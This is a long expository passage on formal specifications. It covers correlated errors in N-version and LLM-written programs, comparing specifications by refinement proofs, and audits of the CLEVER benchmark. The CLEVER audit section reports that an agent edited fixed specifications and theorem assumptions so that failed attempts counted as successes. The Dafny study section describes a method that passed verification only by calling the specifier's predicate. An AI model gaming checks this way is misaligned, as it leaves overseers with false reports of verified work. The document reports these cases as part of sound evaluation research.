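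In general, the probability that both authors get a condition wrong is *p*² plus the variance of the difficulty across conditions. Their errors are independent only if every condition is equally hard, which is unlikely for any real request.

The solution is to choose authors who find different things hard. Littlewood and colleagues describe a later version of the model in which two teams must use different methods. If the conditions that are difficult under one method tend to be easy under the other, joint errors can be rarer than *p*².

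### Twenty-seven programs for one missile problem

Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from N-version programming, in which several people write a program for the same task and the system takes the majority answer. Its advocates assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

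Knight and Leveson had twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a Pascal program from the same requirements. The program had to examine radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. An earlier experiment had used the same problem, so Knight and Leveson could remove ambiguities it had exposed. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another and answered questions by email.

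Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have filtered out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, and eight failed together on two tests. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 tests on which two or more failed.

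About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student handled only one of those cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge, not to the requirements. Students at both universities made the shared mistakes.

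Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Critics objected to the use of students, but the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the shared mistakes. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complain that some advocates of N-version programming misdescribed their work.

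Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, thinks the missile problem may be close to a worst case. The problem combines many conditions with "or", so one true condition can hide errors in the others. When that condition is false, unrelated errors in different programs can all appear at once.

In the published counts, the average program failed 702 times in the million tests, but the average pair failed together only 13 times, so comparing two programs would have exposed about 98 per cent of an average program's failures. These counts correspond to a correlation of about 0.02 in the formula above. Because failures were so rare, even this small correlation produced many times more joint failures than independence would have.

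According to Littlewood and colleagues, groups of three programs using majority voting were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups did worse than some individual programs.

### The same experiment with coding agents

N-version programming was expensive because each extra version cost about as much as the first. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply.

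In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with the original requirements. They used 23 models in five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, and had each model write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-test screen and went on to the million tests.

Over half of those programs, 27, never failed. The other 21 again failed together too often for independence. At least two of them failed on 429 tests, compared with the 115 tests expected if failures were independent. The 21 programs form 210 possible pairs, and in 121 of these both programs failed on exactly the same tests. In 81 of those 121 pairs the two programs were written in different languages, and in 87 they came from different agent systems.

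Most of the overlap came from a mistake in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which two of the launch conditions require. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. Some of the overlap also came from an ambiguity in the requirements, unresolved since the 1980s, about how to measure angles.

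Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one program, with 10,469 failures, produced more than half of all the single-program failures, and two sound programs can easily outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because at least two of their programs shared an error.

### Mixing models, languages and prompts

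Finding out which kinds of variety help in general takes more than one problem. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems. The researchers had twelve models attempt each problem in five languages, using three prompts: plain solution, step-by-step reasoning and unconventional approach. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests.

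On ordinary tests, an average of 65.9 per cent of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the figure was 71.8 per cent. The calculation treats all tests within each group as equally hard, so part of the overlap comes from some tests being harder than others. That part still matters, because shared difficulty is how correlated errors arise in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

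Nogueira and colleagues then simulated majority votes. They calculated how much voting would have improved reliability if failures were independent, and what share of that improvement the simulated votes achieved.

| What the programs had in common | Three programs: same | Three programs: mixed | Five programs: same | Five programs: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% | 24% | 44% |
| Language | 37% | 44% | 37% | 44% |
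| Prompt | 41% | 44% | 42% | 44% |

Mixing models helped most, mixing languages helped a little, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. Which models were mixed also mattered. For groups of three drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, the share was 59 per cent.

The absolute gain was small. A single program solved its problem completely 88 per cent of the time, and a vote among five did so 91 per cent. The most reliable pair of models reached 97 per cent, but GPT-OSS alone reached 98. Adding a weaker author to a strong one doesn't necessarily help if the two settle their differences by voting.

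Programs with the same mistake did not always fail on the same tests. For one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Comparing their outputs could have revealed a problem, but a person who saw two different wrong answers might not have realised that both authors had misunderstood the task in the same way.

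### From programs to specifications

All these experiments measured errors in programs, so applying their results to specifications is an inference. Some shared mistakes would probably disappear in specifications. A specification of the missile problem can require that some circle of the given size contain all three points, so its author doesn't calculate the circle and can't choose the wrong formula. Nogueira and colleagues also found many programs that were too slow or ran out of memory, and a specification that describes only results can't have those faults.

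A specification's author can misread the request in the same way as a programmer, and such misreadings tend to survive testing. In one reactor experiment that Bishop reviews, problems with the written requirements caused 12 of the 104 faults overall, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance tests.

The results of a second reactor experiment are somewhat encouraging. Teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs for the same protection system, and every fault the researchers found by comparing the programs came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Five of those faults occurred in only one program, and two occurred in two programs. The teams had often read the same unclear text differently, so comparing their programs exposed the faults. But the numbers are very small, and a comparison can't reveal a fault that all three teams shared.

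The programs in these studies had also been tested before they were measured. Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing may remove one-off slips and leave the mistakes that many people make. A new specification usually hasn't been tested this way, so a larger share of its errors may be slips that a second author would not repeat. If so, errors in two specifications could be less correlated than errors in two tested programs, but none of these studies measured this.

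### Two agents reading the same clinical trials

*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) comes closer to the situation of two specification authors. It used eligibility criteria from clinical trials, such as a minimum age of 18. One agent, the specifier, turned the numerical criteria into a Dafny predicate, `MatchSpec`, that determines whether a patient qualifies. Another, the implementer, wrote a method to make the same decision. Dafny then checked whether the predicate and the method gave the same answer for every possible patient.

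In a first version, Maji gave both agents the same list of facts, already extracted from the text. Dafny accepted the method on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. The specifications also passed a check in which deliberately altered versions all failed verification. However, the agents had almost nothing to disagree about, because both worked from someone else's interpretation of the text.

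Maji then had each agent read the original text of 96 documents. The implementer no longer saw the specifier's limits, only the names and types of the quantities in the predicate. Both agents had to choose names from a fixed list so that their results could be compared. The table omits documents for which an agent produced nothing usable.

| Specifier | Implementer | Agreement | One agent missed something | Contradiction |
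|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 61.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 22.9% | 42.7% |

Even when one model did both jobs, the two results agreed on only 59.3 per cent of the documents. Agreement fell from 78.6 per cent for documents with one to three numerical limits to 15.4 per cent for those with eight or more. The contradictions ranged from subtle ones, such as "over 18" against "18 or over", to obvious ones, such as "18 or over" against "under 18", which probably arose because one agent had mishandled a criterion for excluding patients.

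Swapping the roles of the two GPT-4.1 models changed agreement from 53.0 to 14.3 per cent. Agreement for the strongest pair was 34.4 per cent, well below that of the older model paired with itself. Averages over three complete runs were close to these figures, although results for individual documents often changed between runs.

The two roles had different prompts, so the design can't establish that the weaker model makes a poor implementer or that newer models read less consistently. The specifier had to read the text literally, while the implementer had to work out the clinical intention and infer limits that the text only implied. Swapping the models therefore also swapped their instructions. Even the 59.3 per cent comes from one model under two sets of instructions, and might have been higher under a single set. Neither of the newest models was tested when paired with itself.

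One of the successful verifications was empty. GPT-4.1-nano wrote a comment that it had found no numerical limits, then a method that only called `MatchSpec` and returned the result. Dafny accepted the method because the proof only compared the specifier's predicate with itself. Removing this case lowers that pair's agreement from 14.3 to 13.2 per cent. Maji's check detects only direct calls to the predicate by name, so it would miss less obvious copying.

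No human expert had marked the correct reading of each document, so the study can't show which agent was right when they differed or how often both were wrong when they agreed. But if each document has one correct reading, at least one agent was wrong whenever they disagreed. They disagreed on 40.7 per cent of documents, so their average error rate must have been at least 20 per cent. The correlation between their errors remains unknown.

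### What two authors can safely share

The list of names and types that the implementer received revealed which criteria the specifier had noticed. If the specifier overlooked an age limit, the implementer's method had no age to check, and Dafny could report agreement although both ignored age. Two authors need some common vocabulary before anyone can compare their specifications, but it is safer to take it from the program's interface, or from somebody who has read the request separately, than from one of the authors.

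Isolation also has a drawback. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because it would have had to restrict conversations between software engineers and systems engineers. Those conversations are an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Two specification authors can partly avoid this conflict by questioning the person who made the request, but not each other. Knight and Leveson did roughly this, and sent an answer to everyone only if the question had exposed a general flaw. A wrong answer sent to everyone would create a shared error.

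The experiments with programs suggest choosing models from different developers before varying the language or the prompt. Giving the two authors different sources may help more than using different models. One author could work from the bank's written rules and the other from records of its past decisions. Outside sources helped in a similar way with Philipp's cryptographic code, where OpenSSH and the official test data exposed faults that the proofs had missed. But if both of the bank's sources reflect a policy it no longer wants, two careful authors will agree on the wrong specification.

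## Comparing two specifications by proof

Maji had a verifier compare one agent's specification with another agent's program. A verifier can also compare two specifications directly, before anyone writes a program. It may prove that they agree or that one is stricter than the other.

### Refinement in one direction and in both

Specification B refines specification A if every program that meets B also meets A. Nobody can examine every program, so the usual test looks at the conditions instead. Let P_A and Q_A be A's precondition and postcondition, and let P_B and Q_B be B's. B refines A when two implications hold for every input and output:

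1. P_A implies P_B.
2. P_A and Q_B together imply Q_A.

These two implications are enough to show that any program that meets B also meets A. If the program receives an input that A allows, then by the first implication B allows it too, so the output satisfies Q_B. By the second implication, the output also satisfies Q_A, as A requires. B is therefore at least as strong as A, because it allows every input that A allows and, for those inputs, requires at least as much of the output.

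The second implication includes P_A because B may cover inputs that A doesn't. Suppose A assumes that a number occurs in a list and requires the program to return its position, while B covers every list and requires −1 when the number is missing. Q_B alone doesn't imply Q_A, because −1 is not a position. But A never applies to a list without the number, so a program written for B can safely replace one written for A. Zaremski and Wing's *Specification Matching of Software Components* compares formal descriptions to find functions in a software library. One of its tests, "plug-in match", omits P_A and would reject this pair. Another, "generalized match", compares each specification as a whole and would accept it.

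Two specifications are equivalent if each refines the other, even if they look different. In one of Zaremski and Wing's examples, a programmer asks for a container of size zero, and the library function is specified to return the empty container. The two descriptions are equivalent, but proving it requires facts about sizes, including that they are never negative.

*On the Refinement Calculus* (Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner, 1988) treats a specification as a program too abstract to run, so a single refinement relation covers every step from the first specification to the code. Comparing two authors' specifications uses the same relation, but here neither specification was written as a more detailed version of the other.

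### Two specifications of a list search

Suppose someone asks for a function that returns the position of a target number in a list, or −1 if the number isn't there. Author A has a fast search in mind, so A assumes a sorted list and accepts any position that holds the target. Author B assumes nothing about the list and requires the first such position. In Dafny, with *a* for the list, *t* for the target and *r* for the result, their conditions are:

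```
predicate PA(a: seq<int>) {
  forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |a| ==> a[i] <= a[j]
}
predicate QA(a: seq<int>, t: int, r: int) {
  (r == -1 && t !in a) || (0 <= r < |a| && a[r] == t)
}
predicate PB(a: seq<int>) { true }
predicate QB(a: seq<int>, t: int, r: int) {
  (r == -1 && t !in a) ||
  (0 <= r < |a| && a[r] == t && t !in a[..r])
}
lemma BRefinesA(a: seq<int>, t: int, r: int)
  requires PA(a)
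  ensures PB(a)
  ensures QB(a, t, r) ==> QA(a, t, r)
{ }
```

`a[..r]` means the part of the list before position *r*. The lemma at the end states that B refines A, and its body is empty because the proof needs no hints. P_B is always true, so P_A implies it. The two postconditions are the same for a missing target. When the target is present, Q_B requires everything Q_A does and also that the target not occur earlier in the list.

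The converse fails on the list [2, 2] with target 2, where A allows the result 1 but B allows only 0. This list is sorted, so adding A's precondition to B would not remove the disagreement. The original request was for "the position" and did not specify which one to return if there were several.

The preconditions differ too. Binary search, which repeatedly halves the part of a sorted list it still has to examine, meets A. On the unsorted list [3, 1, 2] with target 3, it checks the middle element, 1, moves right, finds only the 2 and returns −1. A's precondition excludes that list, but B requires the result 0.

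The owner therefore has two separate questions to answer, and the answers give four possible specifications.

| | Any matching position | First matching position |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted lists only | A | C |
| All lists | D | B |

B refines the other three, and all of them refine A, but that doesn't make B the right choice. Binary search needs about 20 steps in a sorted list of a million numbers, while a program that accepts unsorted lists may have to look at all million. If the lists are always sorted and the caller only wants to know whether the target is present, B adds steps without any benefit.

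C and D are incomparable. C doesn't refine D because it doesn't cover unsorted lists, and D doesn't refine C because it allows the result 1 for [2, 2].

### What an owner should do with the result

A verifier or an AI may prove an implication, find a counterexample to it, or do neither. The possible results of checking both directions fall into four groups.

| Outcome | Evidence needed | Next step for the owner |
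|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | A proof in each direction | Keep the more readable version, then check that some program can meet it |
| One stronger | A proof one way and a counterexample the other way | Decide whether the extra restriction is wanted |
| Incomparable | A counterexample in each direction | Settle each disagreement, then write a new specification |
| Undecided | Neither a proof nor a counterexample in at least one direction | Keep looking for both, and approve nothing yet |

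Two equivalent specifications can still both be wrong if they contain the same error. Comparing them further won't reveal that error, so the owner should spend any remaining time on other kinds of checking.

Two incomparable specifications can be combined by requiring both, but sometimes no program can meet the result. The combined specification allows any input that either author allowed and imposes every postcondition that applies to that input. A program can meet the combination of C and D by returning the first match in a sorted list and any match in an unsorted one. If one author requires the first match and another the last, however, a program searching for 2 in [2, 2] would have to return both 0 and 1. A combined specification should therefore come with evidence that some program can meet it.

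The "one stronger" outcome requires a counterexample. If the proof engineer proves one direction and merely fails to prove the other, the two specifications may still be equivalent, so the result is undecided.

### Different types and unanswerable questions

A verifier can compare two specifications only if they describe the same data. Zaremski and Wing match the functions' types first and then rename the variables consistently. Types alone often can't distinguish one function from another, because 31 of the 47 functions in the C mathematics library take one decimal number and return another.

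Renaming isn't enough if the authors represent the answer differently. One may use −1 for a missing target and another a special "none" value, or one may count positions from 0 and another from 1. Somebody then has to write a translation between the two specifications, and the translation can hide a real disagreement. For example, subtracting 1 from the positions counted from 1 makes the specifications match, but the person who asked for the function will still see different numbers depending on which specification the program follows. The authors can avoid most of these translations by agreeing on the interface first.

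Tools also cannot always decide whether two specifications are equivalent. For any statement S about whole numbers, one specification could require a program to return 0, and another could require it to return 0 if S is true and 1 if S is false. These are equivalent exactly when S is true. A procedure that could compare every pair of specifications could therefore decide whether any statement about whole numbers is true, and logicians have known since the 1930s that no procedure can do this. Cedar's restricted language avoids the problem, but a general language such as Dafny or Lean will always have pairs that its tools cannot compare.

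### CLEVER and its hidden human specifications

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a test of AI systems built around this kind of comparison. It uses 161 of the 164 HumanEval exercises, each with a formal specification written by hand in Lean. The AI gets the exercise's natural-language description and writes its own specification without seeing the handwritten one, which serves as the reference. It must then prove that the two are equivalent. In a second stage, it writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. CLEVER fixes the names and types in advance, so the AI doesn't need to translate between two sets of them.

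Each reference took about 25 minutes to write and another 15 for a colleague to review. Thakur and colleagues also tried to stop an AI from copying the program out of the specification. For the sum of two numbers *x* and *y*, the reference requires the result minus *x* minus *y* to equal zero, instead of requiring the result to equal *x* + *y*. The sum was the only exercise that any of the original systems completed from start to finish, with a limit of ten minutes for each attempt.

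### Equivalent because no program can meet either

CLEVER's equivalence theorem states that, for every program *f*, *f* meets the first specification on all inputs if and only if it meets the second on all inputs. One weakness is that if no program can meet either specification, both sides are false for every *f*, so the theorem is true even if the two specifications differ.

Suppose one author specifies the largest element of a list, another specifies the smallest, and both forget to exclude the empty list. No program can then meet either specification, so the two are equivalent under CLEVER's theorem.

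Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, found two such empty proofs when they ran newer AI systems on CLEVER. In one, the reference specification had no precondition ruling out malformed input, so no program could satisfy the specification on such input.

The two implications that define refinement would catch the mix-up between largest and smallest, because they compare the postconditions for each input and output. For the list [1, 2], the result 1 satisfies the postcondition for the smallest element but not the one for the largest. But the implications wouldn't help if both authors specified the largest element and forgot the empty list. The specifications would then be equivalent but impossible to meet.

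Morgan and colleagues call an impossible specification a "miracle". The extreme case has the precondition "true" and the postcondition "false", and it refines every other specification because "false" implies anything. They call a specification feasible if every input that satisfies the precondition has at least one output that satisfies the postcondition. An owner can ask for a proof of feasibility along with the proof of equivalence. Sosso and colleagues suggest asking for a program that provably meets each specification. This is a stronger check, because an acceptable output may exist without anyone knowing how to compute it.

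### Half of the references were wrong

Sosso and colleagues assessed how well AI agents can verify programs and how reliably existing benchmarks measure this. They ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, and the open agent system OpenHands with Kimi K2.5. When an agent couldn't prove equivalence, it could report that one of the specifications was wrong, or that both were reasonable readings of the description. It had to support either report with an argument.

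The researchers merged the results of Claude's three runs into one verdict for each exercise.

| Verdict | Exercises |
|---|---|
| The human reference was faulty | 80 |
| A helper definition supplied with the exercise was faulty | 1 |
| The reference was sound and Claude matched it | 65 |
| The reference was sound, but Claude's different reading was defensible | 13 |
| Claude produced no valid specification | 2 |

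Claude wrote a valid specification for 159 exercises, or 98.8 per cent, but proved equivalence to the reference for only 67, or 41.6 per cent. The second figure has stronger evidence behind it, because Lean checked the equivalence proofs, while the agents judged validity themselves and the researchers inspected their judgements. The faults found in the references are also better supported than the validity judgements. Sosso and colleagues sent them all to CLEVER's authors, who reviewed and accepted every one and are correcting the benchmark. GPT-5.4 and Kimi, whose results played no part in the verdicts, between them flagged the reference or helper in 77 of the 81 faulty exercises.

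In 21 of the 80 references, the author misread the task. One required the smallest prime number instead of the largest, another required the midpoint between the extremes instead of the median, and a third described decrypting a message instead of encrypting it. In 48 of the 80, the author made mistakes with Lean's notation or types.

Two of those slips are easy to make in any formal language. If an author writes "X and Y implies Z" without brackets, Lean parses it as "(X and Y) implies Z". If the author meant "X and (Y implies Z)", the specification no longer requires X. Twelve references had this fault. Another 15 confused "and" with "implies". For example, a specification of the largest element can safely include "if the list is not empty, the result is in it", but "the list is not empty, and the result is in it" can never hold for an empty list.

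One faulty reference was an example that Thakur and colleagues had used to explain their method. The exercise asks whether a list is a palindrome, meaning that it reads the same in both directions, and has a sum of at most *w*. A one-line specification would be correct, but an AI could copy it as the program. They therefore split it into four conditions:

- If the result is true, the list is a palindrome.
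- If the result is true, the sum is at most *w*.
- If the list is not a palindrome, the result is false.
- If the sum is greater than *w*, the result is false.

The last two only restate the first two. Nothing in them requires the result ever to be true, so a program that always returns "false" satisfies all four. CLEVER includes one of its only four finished correctness proofs for this exercise, but the proof did not reveal the problem, because a correct program also meets the weak specification.

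### Disagreements in which neither author was wrong

In the 13 exercises with defensible alternatives, the description left something open, such as which position to give for a repeated target, whether a filtered list had to keep its original order, or how to treat edge cases like a list whose elements are all equal. These differences correspond to the "one stronger" and "incomparable" outcomes. Of the 22 specifications in Claude's first run that were reasonable but different from the reference, 15 were stronger, one was weaker and six were incomparable. GPT-5.4's were more often weaker (12) than stronger (four), so how strict a specification is seems to depend partly on the model that writes it.

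Another of the 13 involves finding a root of a polynomial, a number at which it equals zero. CLEVER requires both specifications to use a rational number for the answer, because Lean can't compute with real numbers directly. But some polynomials, such as *x*³ + 2, have no rational root. The human author therefore accepted an approximate root, while every AI-written specification required an exact one, which is the natural reading of the description but which no program can always return. The agents couldn't have known that an approximation was acceptable, since the description didn't mention one.

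The researchers tried two ways to bring Claude's specifications closer to the references. Detailed guidelines and worked examples raised the number of valid specifications from 147 to 157, but the number that matched fell from 59 to 56. They then asked Claude to write specifications for several readings of each exercise it hadn't matched. It produced 290 specifications for 105 exercises, and only 15 were equivalent to the reference. Guessing another author's decisions evidently works less well than asking about them. Sosso and colleagues recommend finding and settling the open questions before comparing specifications.

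### Can people be trusted to write the reference?

The argument for a human specification owner depends on the human specification being at least mostly right. In CLEVER, the human reference specifications were wrong about half the time, even though a second person had reviewed each one.

That rate probably overstates the risk for an ordinary owner. CLEVER disguised its specifications so that an AI couldn't copy them, and the palindrome example suggests that the disguise caused some of the faults. Most exercises also took less than an hour, and no real program depended on the result.

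Other collections have similar problems, though fewer of them. In *VeriEquivBench*, Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026) examined 50 expert-written Dafny programs from the DafnySynthesis benchmark. An earlier review had found that 10 per cent of the specifications were wrong. Zeng and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in another nine programs (18 per cent), though some of these problems were in the code. Their main example is unconvincing because they fault a specification for not stating that an array keeps its length, which a Dafny array always does.

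Their method needs no second author. A verifier checks whether the specification allows only the output that the code produces. If the specification allows other outputs, it may be too weak. This check would catch a postcondition that is meant to describe the larger of two numbers but mentions only one of them. It would also reject a specification that deliberately accepts any matching position in a list, and approve one that copied a mistake from the code. When Zeng and colleagues used the method to score AI-written solutions, many of the code and specification pairs that passed were simplified versions that didn't do what the user had asked.

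The CLEVER audit provides better evidence for pairing a human author with an AI. The human references failed mainly through slips in Lean, while Claude's faulty specifications almost always got the meaning wrong, most often by leaving out a condition. Authors who find different things difficult are less likely to make the same mistake, as Littlewood and colleagues' model predicts. Across all runs of the three systems, only three specifications passed as equivalent to a faulty reference because they reproduced its fault, and two more passed because they used the same faulty helper definition.

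Comparing specifications also revealed more faults than writing programs did. When Claude had to write a program and prove that it met the reference, it identified the reference as the problem in only 44 of the 81 faulty exercises. In another 34, it completed the proof. An owner who had locked those 34 specifications and sent them to Claude would have received verified programs and no sign that the specifications were wrong.

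The audit also shows why the owner should control the text. In early runs, Kimi often edited parts of the file it was supposed to leave alone, for example by rewriting a fixed specification or adding an assumption to the theorem. Some of these edits caused failed attempts to be reported as successes, so the researchers added a check that restored the original. The well-argued reports of faulty references also challenged human specifications, but unlike Kimi's edits, they gave the CLEVER team a chance to decide who was right.

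### When a proof of equivalence fails

In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) also compared human and AI specifications of the HumanEval exercises, this time in the proof assistant Rocq. They spent several person-weeks writing and reviewing specifications for all 164 exercises. Six language models then wrote their own from each exercise's description and a correct Python program.

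The researchers first screened the specifications. An AI had to prove that each specification allowed the correct output on every test, with an average of 756 tests per exercise. The researchers rejected a specification if the AI could also prove that it allowed any of ten wrong outputs. Fifty human specifications and 59 AI ones passed, and 29 exercises had one of each.

For those 29 pairs, Gemini 3 Pro Preview tried to prove that each specification implied the other.

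| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both directions proved | 9 |
| One direction proved | 3 |
| Neither direction proved | 17 |

Gemini proved 9 of the 29 pairs of human and AI specifications equivalent, but this does not mean the other 20 pairs differed. In three of them, Gemini had proved only one direction, and the researchers found by hand that all three were equivalent. At least 12 pairs were therefore equivalent, and the true number could be as high as 29.

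A completed proof is reliable because Rocq checks it. A failed attempt can mean either that the specifications differ or that they agree but the proof is hard to find, as with the rule and the formula in Wang and colleagues' diamond-counting task.

Yang and colleagues conclude that a failure provides no definitive information. How much it suggests depends on the prover. Let *e* be the probability that two specifications are equivalent before anyone attempts a proof, and let *p* be the probability that the prover finds a proof if one exists. After a failure, the probability that they are equivalent is:

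*e*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *ep*)

Suppose *e* is 80 per cent. If the prover finds only 30 per cent of the proofs that exist, a failure lowers the probability of equivalence to about 74 per cent. If it finds 95 per cent of them, a failure lowers the probability to about 17 per cent. An owner can estimate *p* by testing the prover on pairs of specifications already known to be equivalent.

Gemini had up to three attempts at each proof and received error messages between attempts. In Sosso and colleagues' study, Claude could work for up to an hour with Lean's search and checking tools, and in its first run it left only four of the 161 comparisons unresolved. The two studies used different models, proof assistants and specifications, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from the extra time and tools.

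Claude could also report that the specifications differed, an option missing from Yang and colleagues' prompt for equivalence proofs. An owner should ask for either a proof or a counterexample in each direction. Counterexamples are usually easy to check. For the list search, Dafny only has to confirm that Q_A allows the result 1 for [2, 2] and that Q_B does not. Looking for results that a specification wrongly allows also helps when there is only one specification, as in "Searching for wrong programs that satisfy the specification".

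## Searching for wrong programs that satisfy the specification

An owner with only one specification has nothing to compare it with, but can ask a person or an AI to look for a degenerate implementation, meaning a program that provably satisfies the specification but plainly defeats its purpose. *claimcheck* (2026) gives the example of a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The owner learns from this that the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

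Large verified systems have had similar gaps. *DafnyCert* describes one in IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny. The code carried out each request exactly once, but the specification did not require that. When researchers disabled the code that discards duplicate requests, the system still passed verification. A bank running the modified system could make the same payment twice if the network delivered the payment order twice.

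The searcher doesn't always have to write a whole program to show the owner a gap in the specification. A single permitted input with a wrong output that the specification accepts is enough, provided some correct program meets the specification. A program that returns the wrong output for that input, and the correct program's output for every other input, then also meets the specification.

### A bank transfer

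Suppose Ana asks her bank to send 30 to Ben. The bank owner's initial specification is that the total amount of money must stay the same and no balance may become negative. The table shows the balances before the transfer and four possible results.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Nothing happens | 100 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Dan gets everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 180 |
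| Cleo's money goes to Dan | 70 | 50 | 0 | 60 |
| Intended result | 70 | 50 | 50 | 10 |

All four results satisfy this specification, so a program that does nothing would pass. The owner should ask what that program failed to do. It should have subtracted the amount from the sender's balance and added it to the recipient's. Requiring only that at least one balance change would not be enough, because a program that moved a single penny would still pass.

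That requirement rules out the first two results but still lets the program give Cleo's money to Dan. A searcher who tried only three accounts would have missed this, because the total and the sender's and recipient's balances determine the third. The owner then requires every other balance to stay the same, which leaves only the intended result.

The specification is now impossible to satisfy in two cases. If Ana sends 30 to herself, her balance must be both 70 and 130, the same contradiction as in Farchi's bank. If Ben tries to send 30, his balance must fall to −10, which the specification forbids. Searching for wrong programs won't reveal either problem, because no program can satisfy the specification on those inputs. The owner should therefore also ask for one sensible program that provably meets it.

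A precondition could exclude transfers where the sender and recipient are the same or the sender has too little money, but the bank can't stop customers from trying to transfer more than they have. The owner can instead require the program to change nothing in either case.

### Proving that only one result is possible

The owner can also use a uniqueness test to check whether any alternative results remain, without searching for them. The test is a proof that any two outputs the specification allows for the same input are equal. In the Dafny version below, `b` lists the balances before a successful transfer, `s` and `r` are the positions of the sender and recipient, and `f` is the amount.

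```
predicate Moved(b: seq<int>, s: int, r: int, f: int, c: seq<int>) {
  0 <= s < |b| && 0 <= r < |b| && |c| == |b| &&
  c[s] == b[s] - f && c[r] == b[r] + f &&
  forall k :: 0 <= k < |b| && k != s && k != r ==> c[k] == b[k]
}
lemma OneResult(b: seq<int>, s: int, r: int, f: int,
                c: seq<int>, d: seq<int>)
  requires Moved(b, s, r, f, c) && Moved(b, s, r, f, d)
  ensures |c| == |d|
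  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |c| ==> c[k] == d[k]
{ }
```

The lemma takes two lists of new balances, `c` and `d`, that both satisfy the specification. In each list the sender has `b[s] - f`, the recipient has `b[r] + f`, and everyone else's balance is unchanged, so the lists are equal. Without the last line of the predicate, the proof would fail, and the result in which Dan gets Cleo's money would be a counterexample.

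The lemma proves that there is at most one result, so there may be none. It holds even when Ana sends money to herself, because then there is no list `c` to compare with `d`. *DafnyCert* deals with this by defining a specification as strong only if it permits some input and allows exactly one output for each permitted input. The tool writes a short program that calls a method twice with the same input, and uses Dafny to prove that the results are equal. Dafny verifies a method call using only the method's contract, so the proof is about the specification, not the code. A verified implementation in the same file shows that some program can meet the specification.

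If the proof fails, the tool changes the code in small ways, keeps the versions that still verify, and looks for an input on which one of them gives a different answer from the original. In one task, the program must compute how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. The postcondition requires only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 passes, even though the original returns 462 for a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

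Of 3,910 Dafny specifications from two benchmarks, 3,323 allowed more than one output for some input. This count is a poor guide to how often careful authors leave gaps, because most of the specifications came from a benchmark whose makers had asked a language model for both a weak and a strong version of each. But even among the specifications that this benchmark labelled strong, 252 of the 359 in single-method files were weak. In one sample, replacing the whole program with one that returned default values was enough to expose 69 per cent of the weak specifications.

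A specification can pass the uniqueness test and still be wrong. Suppose the bank accepts negative amounts, and Ben asks to send −30 to Cleo. The specification then allows exactly one result, in which Ben gains 30 and Cleo loses 30. Every program that meets the specification lets Ben take Cleo's money, so the owner must also require the amount to be positive.

### Specifications that should allow several results

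Many good specifications should fail the uniqueness test, because their owners deliberately leave some choices to the programmer. For example, the list search specification accepts any matching position, and seL4's abstract specification leaves the choice of thread open. A program that generates secret keys must be able to produce many different keys, since an attacker could predict a key that the specification fixed in advance.

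In such cases the owner can require uniqueness only for the parts of the output that matter. Suppose the bank gives every transfer a reference number, and any unused number will do. The owner can try to prove that any two permitted results have the same balances, even if their reference numbers differ. If the proof fails, the owner examines the two results and decides whether the difference is harmless.

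### Right answers from useless programs

A program can return the right output every time and still defeat the specification's purpose. A sorting program that tries one order after another until it finds an increasing one is correct but impractically slow, since 20 items have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders. The uniqueness test can't detect this problem because the output is right.

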